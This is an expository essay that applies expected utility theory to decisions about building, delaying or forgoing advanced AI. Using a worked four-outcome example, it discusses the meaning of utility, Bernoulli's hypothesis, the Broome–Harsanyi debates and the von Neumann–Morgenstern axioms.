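# Using utility theory to evaluate the outcomes of advanced AI

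## The task and the terms it needs

Expected utility theory is a method for ranking options whose results are uncertain. An evaluator gives each possible result a number, called its utility. For each option, the evaluator multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds up the products. The option with the largest total ranks first. Daniel Bernoulli first stated something like this rule precisely in an eighteenth-century debate about the value of gambles, and it is still the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. Philosophers and economists now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence, where the possible results range from great abundance to human extinction.

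Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) shows the arithmetic with a small example. Someone with an appointment can walk and arrive a little late, or take a bus, which will arrive early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Bradley scores walking at −1 in either kind of traffic, and the bus at 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy. If light and heavy traffic are equally likely, the bus's expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. This is higher than −1, so the bus is the better choice. Walking would be better if the probability of heavy traffic were above two-thirds.

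The same calculation could be used for a decision about AI, but its inputs would be harder to estimate. A commuter can base the probabilities and utilities on past experience of traffic and of being late. An evaluator of advanced AI has to assign a probability and a utility to outcomes nobody has experienced, such as human extinction or a political regime that can never fall.

### Choices facing AI developers in late 2026

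AI companies already face decisions of this kind. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that two leading American AI companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that both had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Staff were debating whether to keep future models of that strength for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

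On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its latest model from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if safety work has not gone well enough by then. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Earlier that month a group of nonprofits had sought a broader halt, asking a California court to bar five companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits on model development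 that each company would promise not to cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone, according to Kaplan's summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

The evaluator's job is to rank the options, which include building, releasing, holding back, delaying and forgoing advanced AI systems. Amodei, whose company sells such systems, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore objects to ranking the options as if AI development were a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

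Expected utility theory can accommodate this point, but the point affects how the evaluator sets up the problem. In the standard layout, which Bradley credits to Leonard Savage, the options are the rows of a table and the possible states of the world are its columns. Savage required the states to be causally independent of the choice. Traffic nearly meets this requirement, since one more passenger on the bus does not congest the road. "Developers lose control of the model" does not meet it, because a developer who spends another year on safety work may change how likely that is. The simplest solution is to drop the columns and list each option's possible results, with the probability of each under that option.

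### Four futures

An outcome is one way things might turn out, specified in every respect that matters to the evaluation. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Every option gives the evaluator a prospect to assess.

An invented example with four outcomes is enough for most purposes. In it, a developer can go ahead with an advanced AI system or forgo it. F is a flourishing world with advanced AI. S is the world without the system, which continues much as it is now. X is human extinction. L is lock-in, in which a bad regime takes control and keeps it for a very long time, and no one can undo it.

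| Outcome | Probability if the developer goes ahead | Probability if the developer forgoes the system |
|---|---|---|
| F (flourishing with advanced AI) | 0.85 | 0 |
| S (the world without the system) | 0 | 1 |
| X (extinction) | 0.10 | 0 |
| L (lock-in under a bad regime) | 0.05 | 0 |

These probabilities are made up. The second column is also simplified, because it assumes that a company that refuses to build gets S for certain. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. If it leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, the company faces another gamble instead of a certain S, with its own chances of X and L. A delay would need a third column. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, and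 an evaluator would have to estimate that reduction in numbers.

Four outcomes is also very few. F covers both a world in which everybody shares the gains and one in which a handful of firms keep most of them. Bradley treats the level of detail as a trade-off, because too sparse a description omits things the decision depends on, while too rich a description takes more effort than it is worth or requires judgements nobody can make. An evaluator who cares about who gets the gains should split F in two. The split doesn't change the totals, provided that the old number for F was the average of the two new ones, weighted by how likely each is. Outcomes can also differ in how they came about. If it matters whether people consented to the gamble, the evaluator should list flourishing after a gamble they accepted and flourishing after one nobody asked them about as separate outcomes.

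The last term is expectation, which means a probability-weighted average. If the world population is 8 billion and we count only deaths from extinction, going ahead has an expectation of 0.10 × 8 billion, or 800 million deaths. On these assumptions either everyone dies or no one does, so the figure is a way of weighing the two possibilities together, not a prediction that 800 million people will die.

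### Preferred and better

A preference ordering ranks outcomes and prospects by what someone prefers, while a betterness ordering ranks them by which is better, whatever anyone prefers. For example, someone who will die without a drug that only advanced AI could discover may want AI development to go ahead at odds that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse. Their preference orderings differ, and neither determines which prospect is better.

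Both kinds of ordering have to be transitive, which means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Decision Theory* sets out the "money pump" argument that preferences must be transitive. Suppose someone likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, this person will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back, ending up with A again but less money. The transitivity of betterness needs no such argument if the philosopher John Broome is right that it is part of what "better" means.

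An ordering must also be complete, meaning that for any two items, either one ranks above the other or they tie. This condition is harder to accept. The Stanford entry raises the question of whether anyone should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. An evaluator might well find X and L just as hard to compare. Economists who identify preference with choice avoid the problem, because people faced with a choice always end up doing something. But their approach does not help anyone who wants to know which outcome is better.

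### Numbers that rank and numbers that measure

If an ordering of a finite list of outcomes is complete and transitive, we can always assign numbers that match it, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. These numbers are ordinal, meaning they represent only the order, so any other numbers in the same order are equally correct.

That makes them useless for weighing risks, as the four futures show. Suppose an evaluator ranks F first, then S, then X, with L last, and labels them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The expectation of going ahead is

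0.85 × 4 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.65,

which beats the 3 for S. Now relabel the same ranking 10, 9, 2 and 1. Going ahead comes to 8.75, S stands at 9, and the developer should forgo the system. The evaluator has not changed their mind about anything, yet the verdict has flipped. (Swapping the places of X and L makes no difference to this.)

What the sum needs is cardinal numbers, whose differences can be compared as well as their order. Temperature is the familiar case. To turn Celsius into Fahrenheit, multiply by 1.8 and add 32. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and it stays so in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios do not survive: 20 is twice 10, but 68 is not twice 50. A rescaling like this, which changes only the zero and the size of the unit, is an affine transform. For utilities it has the form

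u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

The expectation of u′ is a times the expectation of u, plus b. This holds for every prospect, so their ranking doesn't change. If 10, 9, 2 and 1 had been real cardinal utilities, doubling them and adding 5 would give 25, 23, 9 and 7. Going ahead would then have an expected utility of 22.5, against 23 for S, so forgoing would still rank higher.

It helps to write the comparison in differences alone. If the evaluator ranks prospects by expected utility, going ahead beats S exactly when

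0.85 × [u(F) − u(S)] > 0.10 × [u(S) − u(X)] + 0.05 × [u(S) − u(L)].

The left side is the gain from success and the right side is the losses from the two disasters, each multiplied by its probability. If X and L were equally bad, the choice would depend only on the ratio of the loss in going from S to disaster to the gain in going from S to F. Going ahead would be better if that ratio were less than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Ranking the outcomes is not enough to determine the ratio.

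A cardinal utility scale leaves the choice of zero point and unit open, and forgetting this leads to two common mistakes. The first is to give extinction a utility of zero and then conclude that extinction is neutral. The zero is a chosen starting point, like the freezing point of water in Celsius. The second is to add or compare different people's utilities without first establishing a common unit. Two people can rank all options and gambles identically even though one finds the options wonderful or dreadful and the other sees little difference between them. An evaluation on behalf of everyone alive therefore has to base its common unit on something other than people's rankings.

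### Existential catastrophe

Writers on AI risk often call the worst outcomes "existential catastrophes". Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why defining the term as extinction does not quite work. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the extinction must at least be premature. Some futures would also be about as bad even if humans survived. Greaves's examples include a collapse from which advanced civilisation never recovers and a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to control the whole world permanently.

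Under a broader definition, close to the one Greaves favours, an event is an existential catastrophe if it would destroy more than some large, set fraction of the expected value at stake in humanity's future. The amount at stake is the expected value of the future as things stand minus what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Greaves thinks 90% is a possible threshold and 50% is also reasonable. Because the test compares two differences in value, it does not depend on where the scale has its zero.

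X counts as an existential catastrophe, and so does L if life under the regime is bad enough. The definition assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, which Greaves acknowledges is controversial. It also classifies outcomes but doesn't rank prospects. In the example, going ahead carries a 15% chance of existential catastrophe, and whether that is too high depends on how good F is compared with S.

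### The steps of an evaluation

To get from the table of four futures to a verdict, an evaluator has to do roughly the following, in this order.

1. Say what the utility number means: whether it records somebody's preferences or how good an outcome is.
2. Derive the numbers for F, S, X and L, so that the gaps between them have a basis and are not just labels.
3. Find probabilities for events that have never happened, to replace the invented 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05.
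4. Decide whether risk is bad in itself, or whether the probability-weighted average already says all there is to say about it.
5. Set a common scale for things as unlike as extra wealth, longer lives and the death of everyone.
6. Count people, which means deciding whether those whom an extinction would prevent from ever living belong in the sum.
7. Set limits, if there are any, on how high or low utility can go. Without them a tiny chance of a vast outcome can outweigh everything else.
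8. Work out how to value lock-in, where later generations cannot correct the mistake.
9. Compute the totals, then check how far each earlier answer could move before the ranking of the options changed.

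## What the utility number stands for

Before putting a number on F, S, X or L, an evaluator has to decide what the number represents. Economists and philosophers have used "utility" to mean an object's usefulness, a person's wellbeing, and a score that only describes what somebody would choose. We may learn nothing about how bad extinction would be from a score of the last kind. The economist and philosopher John Broome has criticized this ambiguity since 1991.

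### How the word changed its meaning

In plain English, utility means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham, who popularized utilitarianism, narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, or to prevent their opposites (Broome, *Utility*, 1991). The economist W. S. Jevons adopted this definition in the 1870s, but later economists began to use the word for the good that an object produces (Broome, *Utility*, 1999 reprint). For example, a medicine has utility in Bentham's sense because it helps the patient, while in the later sense the patient's utility is how well off the patient is.

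The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, traces the next change to Vilfredo Pareto and especially to John Hicks's work of 1939. Economists stopped treating utility as an amount of happiness. They defined it as the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, so that

u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B.

Harsanyi gives two reasons for the change. It freed economics from an outdated psychology of pleasure-seeking, and it replaced something only introspection can detect with choices, which an observer can see. The change also made "people maximise their utility" true by definition. A woman who gives away her savings maximises her utility if that is what she prefers to do, whether or not she is better off afterwards. Harsanyi points out that economists could restate their theory without mentioning utility, though this would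 be less convenient.

Expected utility theory needs a stricter definition of utility than one that accepts any numbers in the right order. Broome's *Lessons from economics* calls the stricter kind "expectational utility". The utility of a prospect must equal the expectation of its outcomes' utilities, and the person must prefer whichever prospect has the higher utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms. A person's expectational utility functions are all affine transforms of each other, so expectational utility is cardinal.

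Neither definition mentions wellbeing, but economists also kept using "utility" in the older sense. When they judge policies, they often write the value of a state of affairs as a function of everyone's utilities, W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ), where "utility" has to mean how well each person's life goes. Broome thinks nobody should use the word that way, because English already has "good", "wellbeing", "benefit" and "better for", and the extra term has led people into a mistake about risk.

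### Risk to wellbeing

Suppose a person's wellbeing can be 0, 1 or 2, where the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Suppose the person's expectational utility is the square root of their wellbeing. The utilities are then 0, 1 and about 1.41.

| Prospect | Expected wellbeing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 50% chance of 2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 60% chance of 2, otherwise 0 | 1.2 | 0.85 |

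The certain 1 and the even gamble have the same expected wellbeing, but the certain 1 has clearly higher expected utility. When the chance of 2 rises to 60%, the gamble has higher expected wellbeing but still has lower expected utility, and it doesn't match the certain 1 in expected utility until the chance reaches about 71%. Someone with this utility function fully obeys expected utility theory. They just don't think that a chance of gaining a unit of wellbeing makes up for an equal chance of losing one.

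The square root is a concave function, meaning it rises more and more slowly. If utility is a concave function of good, risk to good is bad. If utility curves the other way, like the square of wellbeing, risk to good is desirable. Risk to good is neutral only when utility is an affine function of good. Broome calls the assumption that it is neutral "Bernoulli's hypothesis". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state this hypothesis as the rule that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another if and only if its expected wellbeing is at least as great.

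Bernoulli's hypothesis is hard to believe at first sight. Broome imagines that the goodness of a day depends only on how many hours a person spends thinking about deep philosophical problems. The hypothesis then implies that an hour for certain is no better than an even chance of two hours or none. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to playing double-or-quits with wellbeing, since the hypothesis also implies that an even chance of doubling everything good in a life or losing it all is exactly as good as keeping what one has.

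The same question can decide whether to go ahead with an AI system. Give the four futures invented amounts of good, on a scale that starts from the worst of them: 0 for L, 4 for X, 81 for S and 100 for F. With the probabilities used earlier, the expectation of good from going ahead is

0.85 × 100 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 85.4,

which is more than the 81 for S. Now let utility be the square root of good, so that F gets 10, S gets 9, X gets 2 and L gets 0. Going ahead comes to

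0.85 × 10 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.7,

which is less than the 9 for S. An evaluator who averages the good and one who averages its square root can agree on the probabilities and on how good each future is, and still reach opposite verdicts. They differ only over whether risk to good is bad.

Daniel Bernoulli himself was not confused by the word "utility". Writing in Latin in 1738, he averaged *emolumentum*, which Broome would translate as "good" or "benefit", though the 1954 English translation has "utility". Bernoulli showed that we need not be neutral about risk to money. A certain $100 can be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing, since the second $100 may do less good than the first. But averaging benefit assumes that we should be neutral about risk to benefit, and according to Broome, nobody asked whether that was right for two centuries. Economists found this hypothesis so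 unattractive that by the early twentieth century expected utility theory had fallen into disrepute. Von Neumann and Morgenstern revived the theory in a form that did not depend on it.

### Arrow's square and Harsanyi's mistake

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not make this independence clear, but the economist Kenneth Arrow saw it. In a 1951 passage that Broome quotes, Arrow observed that we could square the numbers on their scale and say that the person maximises the expected square root of the new numbers.

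For instance, suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 2 and 3. The person prefers the middle one to an even gamble on the other two, because 2 is more than 1.5. On the squared scale, the outcomes score 0, 4 and 9. A plain average would now get the preference wrong, because it gives the gamble 4.5, which is more than 4. Taking square roots before averaging corrects this, since it gives 2 and 1.5 again. Both descriptions fit the person's choices. The original scale is more convenient because a plain average is enough, but Arrow thought that this convenience gave it no special ethical significance.

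Arrow added that saying otherwise would let the distribution of income be "governed by the tastes of individuals for gambling". Suppose two people have the same needs, but one is much more cautious about gambling with money. The cautious person's utility levels off sooner as income rises. A planner who added up these utilities could give the two people different incomes merely because one dislikes taking chances.

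Harsanyi drew the opposite conclusion in 1975, arguing that a von Neumann-Morgenstern function does more than express an attitude to risk. "As its name shows, it is a utility function", he wrote, and its primary task is to indicate how much subjective importance a person assigns to various goals. Broome replies that this mistakes economists' jargon for English. In English "utility" means usefulness, but in economics it officially means the value of a function that represents preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined their version to represent choices under risk, and Harsanyi interpreted it as an amount of wellbeing because of its name.

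The habit has spread to philosophers. Broome's example is an influential 2009 paper by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. They use "utility" to mean how well a person's life is going and also assume that it is expectational, which commits them to Bernoulli's hypothesis without an argument for it.

In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, Harsanyi (1987) pointed out that the theory disregards any utility or disutility in the act of gambling itself, and complained that people who overlook this misinterpret its utility functions. The theory leaves out a gambler's thrill at the roulette table and a nervous person's dread while the wheel spins, so its utility functions represent the person's attitude to the outcomes.

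This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the utilities reflect a liking for gambling, but it does not establish Bernoulli's hypothesis. The person in the square-root example may have no feelings about gambling itself and still judge that an even chance of 2 does not make up for an even chance of ending up with 0. The theory permits that judgement.

Amartya Sen raised a similar objection in the 1970s, in an exchange with Harsanyi that Greaves quotes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Sen agreed that von Neumann-Morgenstern values matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw no obligation to mean those values whenever we talk about welfare. Harsanyi called this a "camouflage operation" because he thought Sen would be adding up people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, as utilitarians do, while refusing to call them measures of welfare.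 This reply doesn't defeat Sen's objection, because someone can accept the sum and still ask whether its terms are amounts of welfare or some nonlinear function of them.

Sen (1991) replied to Broome about the word "utility" in *Utility: Ideas and Terminology*. Sen's later books still use the word for happiness, pleasure or the fulfilment of desire, depending on the version of utilitarianism under discussion. This is harmless as long as the writer says which is meant. Problems arise when someone estimates a number from choices between gambles and then reports it as an amount of happiness.

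### From preferred to better

Even if Harsanyi were right about risk, a person's utilities would measure their good only if whatever they prefer is also better for them. Welfare economists tend to assume this. In *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?* (2010), Broome says Harsanyi's influence was a major reason that utilitarians also turned towards preferences.

Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, considers the assumption obviously false, because people make mistakes. Broome brushed his teeth thoroughly, believing it was good for them, until his dentist hinted that the brushing was wearing them out. If the dentist was right, Broome preferred what was worse for him. Harsanyi accepted that people make such mistakes, and thought ethics should rely on informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. In Harsanyi's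 example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which won't work against it. Medicine A is the best treatment, so Ron's informed preference is for A.

Yet a whole population can be well informed and still prefer the worse option. Broome describes a valley where everyone knows a great flood is coming. The river will burst either its left bank or its right, ruining the farmers on that side, while those on the other side grow rich because their competitors have gone. The government could prevent the flood by taxing everyone to pay for the work, which would leave them all modestly prosperous. Each farmer is optimistic and thinks the river will probably flood the other side.

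Suppose ruin has a utility of 0, modest prosperity 6 and wealth 10 (the numbers are invented). If every farmer believes they have a 70% chance of being spared, each expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 from doing nothing, and prefers that to the 6 from prevention. But whichever way the river goes, half the farmers will get 0 and half will get 10, an average of 5. Broome asks readers to imagine ruin bad enough that they agree prevention is better. The farmers then unanimously prefer the worse option. None of them need be irrational, because nothing like this flood has happened before and there is no objectively correct probability. Advanced AI could present the same problem if most people, or most companies, expected to be among the winners.

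Broome is inclined to think that the government should leave the river alone, since everyone opposes the work. What a democracy ought to do can differ from what would be better, so an evaluator has to know which of the two the utility number stands for.

Economists designed the axioms of utility theory for the relation "prefers". In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, Broome (1999) applies them to "is better than". If betterness among prospects satisfies the axioms, it has an expectational utility function, just as a person's preferences do. Then u(F) > u(S) means that F is better than S, even if most people would rather have S.

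Some economists suspect that working with a person's good, instead of their preferences, is paternalistic. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, answers that merely speaking of a person's good is not paternalism, and that working with good is the more general method. It covers cases where preferences determine what is good for someone and cases where they don't.

### Why Bernoulli may have been right

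Replacing preference with betterness doesn't settle Bernoulli's hypothesis, because a betterness ordering could also count risk to good as bad. Broome still thinks there is a serious case for the hypothesis, one that doesn't depend on the word "utility". To ask whether utility measures amounts of good, we first need to know what an amount of good is. Broome finds it plausible that one amount is greater than another if it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. We do this weighing when we evaluate gambles, for example.

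Suppose that S for certain is better than an even gamble between F and X. The gamble offers a chance of gaining the difference between S and F, and an equal chance of losing the difference between S and X. Since the gamble is worse overall, the possible loss counts for more than the possible gain, and on Broome's account we might therefore take it to be the larger amount. Expectational utility agrees, because

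u(S) > ½·u(F) + ½·u(X)

rearranges to

u(S) − u(X) > u(F) − u(S).

Broome calls this argument weak on its own. The loss may be no larger than the gain, and the gamble may be worse because risk to good is itself bad. He thinks the argument becomes much stronger if the same utilities also determine how one person's benefits weigh against another's, as a theorem of Harsanyi's implies.

Anyone who still rejects the hypothesis needs another way to measure amounts of good. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several, and most of them depend on assumptions that are just as open to dispute:

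- **Trading off years.** If living *n* years in some state is as good as living one year in a good state, the first state scores 1/*n*. This assumes that a life's wellbeing is the sum of the wellbeing in its years, so that extra years never bring diminishing returns.
- **Trading off people.** If *n* people in some state balance one person in the good state, that state again scores 1/*n*. This assumes from the start that we should add up wellbeing across people.
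- **Counting steps of pleasure.** The unit is the smallest increase a person can notice. This assumes that only pleasure matters, and it implies that a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income.
- **Ranking changes directly.** If moving from a neutral outcome to some other outcome is as good as moving from there to a good one, the middle outcome lies halfway between them. This is the most general of the methods.

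An evaluator could apply the last method to the four futures by asking whether going from X to S is a bigger improvement than going from S to F, and by how much. If the evaluator can answer firmly without relying on preferences between gambles, Bernoulli's hypothesis is a substantive claim and might be false.

Greaves doubts that our ordinary concept of wellbeing is precise enough to determine how large a difference in wellbeing is. She compares it with the size of cubic boxes. Everyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" might mean twice the width or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. If "wellbeing" is vague in the same way, differences in wellbeing had no precise size for Harsanyi to get wrong, and he was free to stipulate that they are whatever the gambles imply. Greaves quotes Broome, who similarly doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea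 of how much better one thing is than another.

This stipulation defines amounts of good by the gambles that are worth taking, so we can't use those amounts as independent evidence that a gamble is worth taking. Suppose an evaluator says that losing S to extinction would be only ten times as large a change as gaining F, and concludes that a 5% risk of extinction is acceptable. If the "ten times" came from judgements about such gambles, the argument is circular. To persuade anyone else, the evaluator would have to get the figure some other way or defend the judgements about gambles directly.

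### Reading a utility for extinction

Assigning extinction a utility of −1,000,000 means nothing until the evaluator also says which ordering the number represents, where the zero is and what the unit is. The table shows a simplified choice between S for certain and a gamble that ends in either F or X. It keeps the utility of X, extinction, at −1,000,000 and varies the utilities of S and F.

| u(S) | u(F) | Highest chance of X at which the gamble is as good as S |
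|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about one in a million |
| 0 | 10,000,000 | about 91% |
| −2,000,000 | 0 | 100%, because X ranks above S |

With S at 0 and F at 1, the unit is the gain from S to F, and the evaluator would accept almost no risk of extinction. With F at ten million, the loss from extinction is only a tenth of the gain, and the evaluator would accept a risk that most people would find insane. In the last row, extinction would be an improvement on the world as it is. The unit could also be something else, such as the badness of one death. If S is at 0, a score of −1,000,000 would then make extinction only as bad as a million deaths, even though it would kill everyone alive.

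Rescaling causes the opposite problem, because it makes the same evaluation look different. If an evaluator adds a million to every number in the top row, extinction scores 0. The entry *utility function* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, warns against confusing expected utility with utilitarianism, a moral philosophy with a similar name. An evaluator can use the formula without believing that the good is a sum of people's wellbeing.

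Which ordering the numbers represent matters as much as their scale. If they represent a developer's preferences, a utility of −1,000,000 for extinction reflects which risks of extinction that developer would take, and someone else can assign a different number without either person being mistaken. If they represent betterness, two evaluators whose numbers imply different rankings disagree about which prospect is better.

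Broome advises thinking comparatively, which means deciding what is better than what before choosing numbers. In those terms, the top row of the table means that the world without the system (S) is exactly as good as a gamble with one chance in 1,000,001 of extinction (X) and flourishing otherwise. Anyone who thinks the gamble is clearly worse than S should give X a lower number, or a higher one if they think it is clearly better.

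## Deriving utilities from comparisons of gambles

An evaluator can work out utilities from judgments about which gambles are better than others, under conditions given by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Lara Buchak, in a handbook chapter also called *Decision Theory*, points out that people may be unable to find their utilities by introspection and that, given the theorem, they don't need to.

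The theorem also changed how philosophers defend expected utility. They used to argue that the option with the higher expected utility does better over many repetitions. Buchak reports that such defences have fallen out of favour and that philosophers now argue for the theorem's conditions instead. The long-run argument never applied to extinction, because a civilisation that goes extinct can't repeat the gamble.

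The method relies on the standard gamble, which the Stanford entry *Decision Theory* illustrates with holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To score Bangkok, we find the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam that this person considers exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If a tiny chance of Cardiff had been enough, Bangkok would have scored only a little above Amsterdam.

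Inferring a utility of 0.75 from a 3/4 chance assumes that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, which is the rule a sceptic wants justified. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Preference* describes this as applying the rule backwards, since we work out utilities from choices instead of choices from utilities. The method fails if someone ranks Bangkok between the other two cities but prefers it to every gamble between them, because then no utility for Bangkok fits their preferences. The theorem's axioms rule out cases like this.

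### The axioms

A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B", A ≻ B means "A is better than B", and A ~ B means "A and B are equally good". A and B can be outcomes or prospects, and pA + (1 − p)B is a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Anyone measuring preferences can read "better than" as "preferred to".

1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
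3. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a probability p for which B ~ pA + (1 − p)C. No outcome is so good or so bad that no odds could balance it.
4. Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. A part that two gambles have in common makes no difference to which is better.

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* explains the reasoning behind independence with a coin toss that sends a traveller to either Freedonia or Sylvania. A second gamble is identical except that the Freedonia trip comes with extra travel money. If the Freedonia trip is better with the money than without it, the second gamble should be better than the first, whatever the traveller thinks of Sylvania. Likewise, if two plans for releasing an AI model carry the same 10% chance of extinction, the choice between them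 should depend only on what happens in the other 90% of cases.

*Preference* lists a fifth condition, reduction, which other presentations build into the definition of a gamble. Under this condition, two gambles are equally good if they lead to the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, however many stages they have. For example, a 50% chance of starting a training run that has a 20% chance of ending in extinction is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction.

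Completeness, continuity and independence all have serious critics. Some futures may not be comparable, some people would not accept any chance of extinction, however small, and many people violate independence without seeming irrational. Later sections discuss these objections.

### How the axioms produce numbers

According to the theorem, an ordering of gambles over a finite list of outcomes satisfies these axioms if and only if some utility function represents it, meaning that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Here is an outline of the proof that the axioms imply such a function.

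1. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so the list has a best and a worst. Give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. (If they tie, all the outcomes are equally good and there is nothing to measure.)
2. Of two gambles between the best and the worst outcome, the one with the higher chance of the best is better. Suppose one gives an 87% chance of the best and the other gives 84%. They have in common an 84% chance of the best and a 13% chance of the worst. They differ only in the remaining 3%, where the first gives the best outcome and the second gives the worst. By independence, that 3% decides the matter.
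3. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. Because of step 2, it can match only one such gamble. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility.
4. Take any prospect with outcomes O₁, O₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …. Independence allows us to replace each outcome with its matching gamble without making the prospect better or worse. The result is a two-stage gamble that always ends in either the best outcome or the worst. By reduction, it is as good as a single gamble in which the chance of the best outcome is p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …. This sum is the prospect's expected utility.
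5. Every prospect now has an equivalent gamble between the best and the worst outcome. By step 2, the prospect whose equivalent has the higher chance of the best is better, and that chance is its expected utility.

The numbers 1 and 0 in the first step were arbitrary. Suppose u′ is another expectational utility function for the same ordering. Each outcome O is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u(O), so u′ has to give the two the same score:

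u′(O) = u(O) × u′(best) + [1 − u(O)] × u′(worst).

Rearranging gives

u′(O) = [u′(best) − u′(worst)] × u(O) + u′(worst).

This has the form a·u + b with a > 0, so u′ is an affine transform of u. Once the evaluator has chosen utilities for any two outcomes they don't rank equally, the comparisons determine the rest.

### Numbers for the four futures

To apply the method to F, S, X and L, suppose the evaluator makes two judgements. The first is that S for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of F and a 20% chance of X. The second is that X for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of F and an 80% chance of L.

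Set F at 1 and X at 0. The first judgement gives

u(S) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

L is worse than X, so no gamble between F and X can match it. For an outcome outside the two fixed points, *Preference* puts that outcome into the gamble and matches the gamble to one of the fixed points. The second judgement does this for L, because it says that

0 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × u(L),

so u(L) = −0.25. The minus sign means only that L is worse than X, which happens to be at zero. With the probabilities used earlier, going ahead scores

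0.85 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × (−0.25) = 0.8375.

That is more than the 0.8 for S, so the developer should go ahead.

The evaluator could have reached this verdict without utilities by replacing X with its matching gamble wherever it occurs. S is as good as an 80% chance of F and a 20% chance of X. Since X is as good as a 20% chance of F with L otherwise, S is as good as an 84% chance of F (80% plus a fifth of 20%) with L otherwise. Going ahead has an 85% chance of F and a 10% chance of X, so it is as good as an 87% chance of F with L otherwise, and is therefore better than S. These percentages are also the expected utilities on a scale that puts F at 1 and L at 0. Multiplying a utility on the first scale by 0.8 and adding 0.2 converts it to this scale.

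The system's expected utility is only slightly higher than the utility of S. If the evaluator had been indifferent between S and a gamble with an 84% rather than an 80% chance of F, and X otherwise, S would have had a utility of 0.84 and the developer should have forgone the system.

### A representation is not a reason

Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists seldom separate the problem of measuring someone's degrees of belief and desire from the problem of justifying claims about the properties of rational beliefs and desires. The standard gamble is an answer to the measurement problem. Many writers have also used the theorem for justification, and *Preference* sets out their argument: a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms; by the theorem, some utility function then represents those preferences as maximising its expectation; that function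 is the person's true utility function; so a rational person maximises expected utility.

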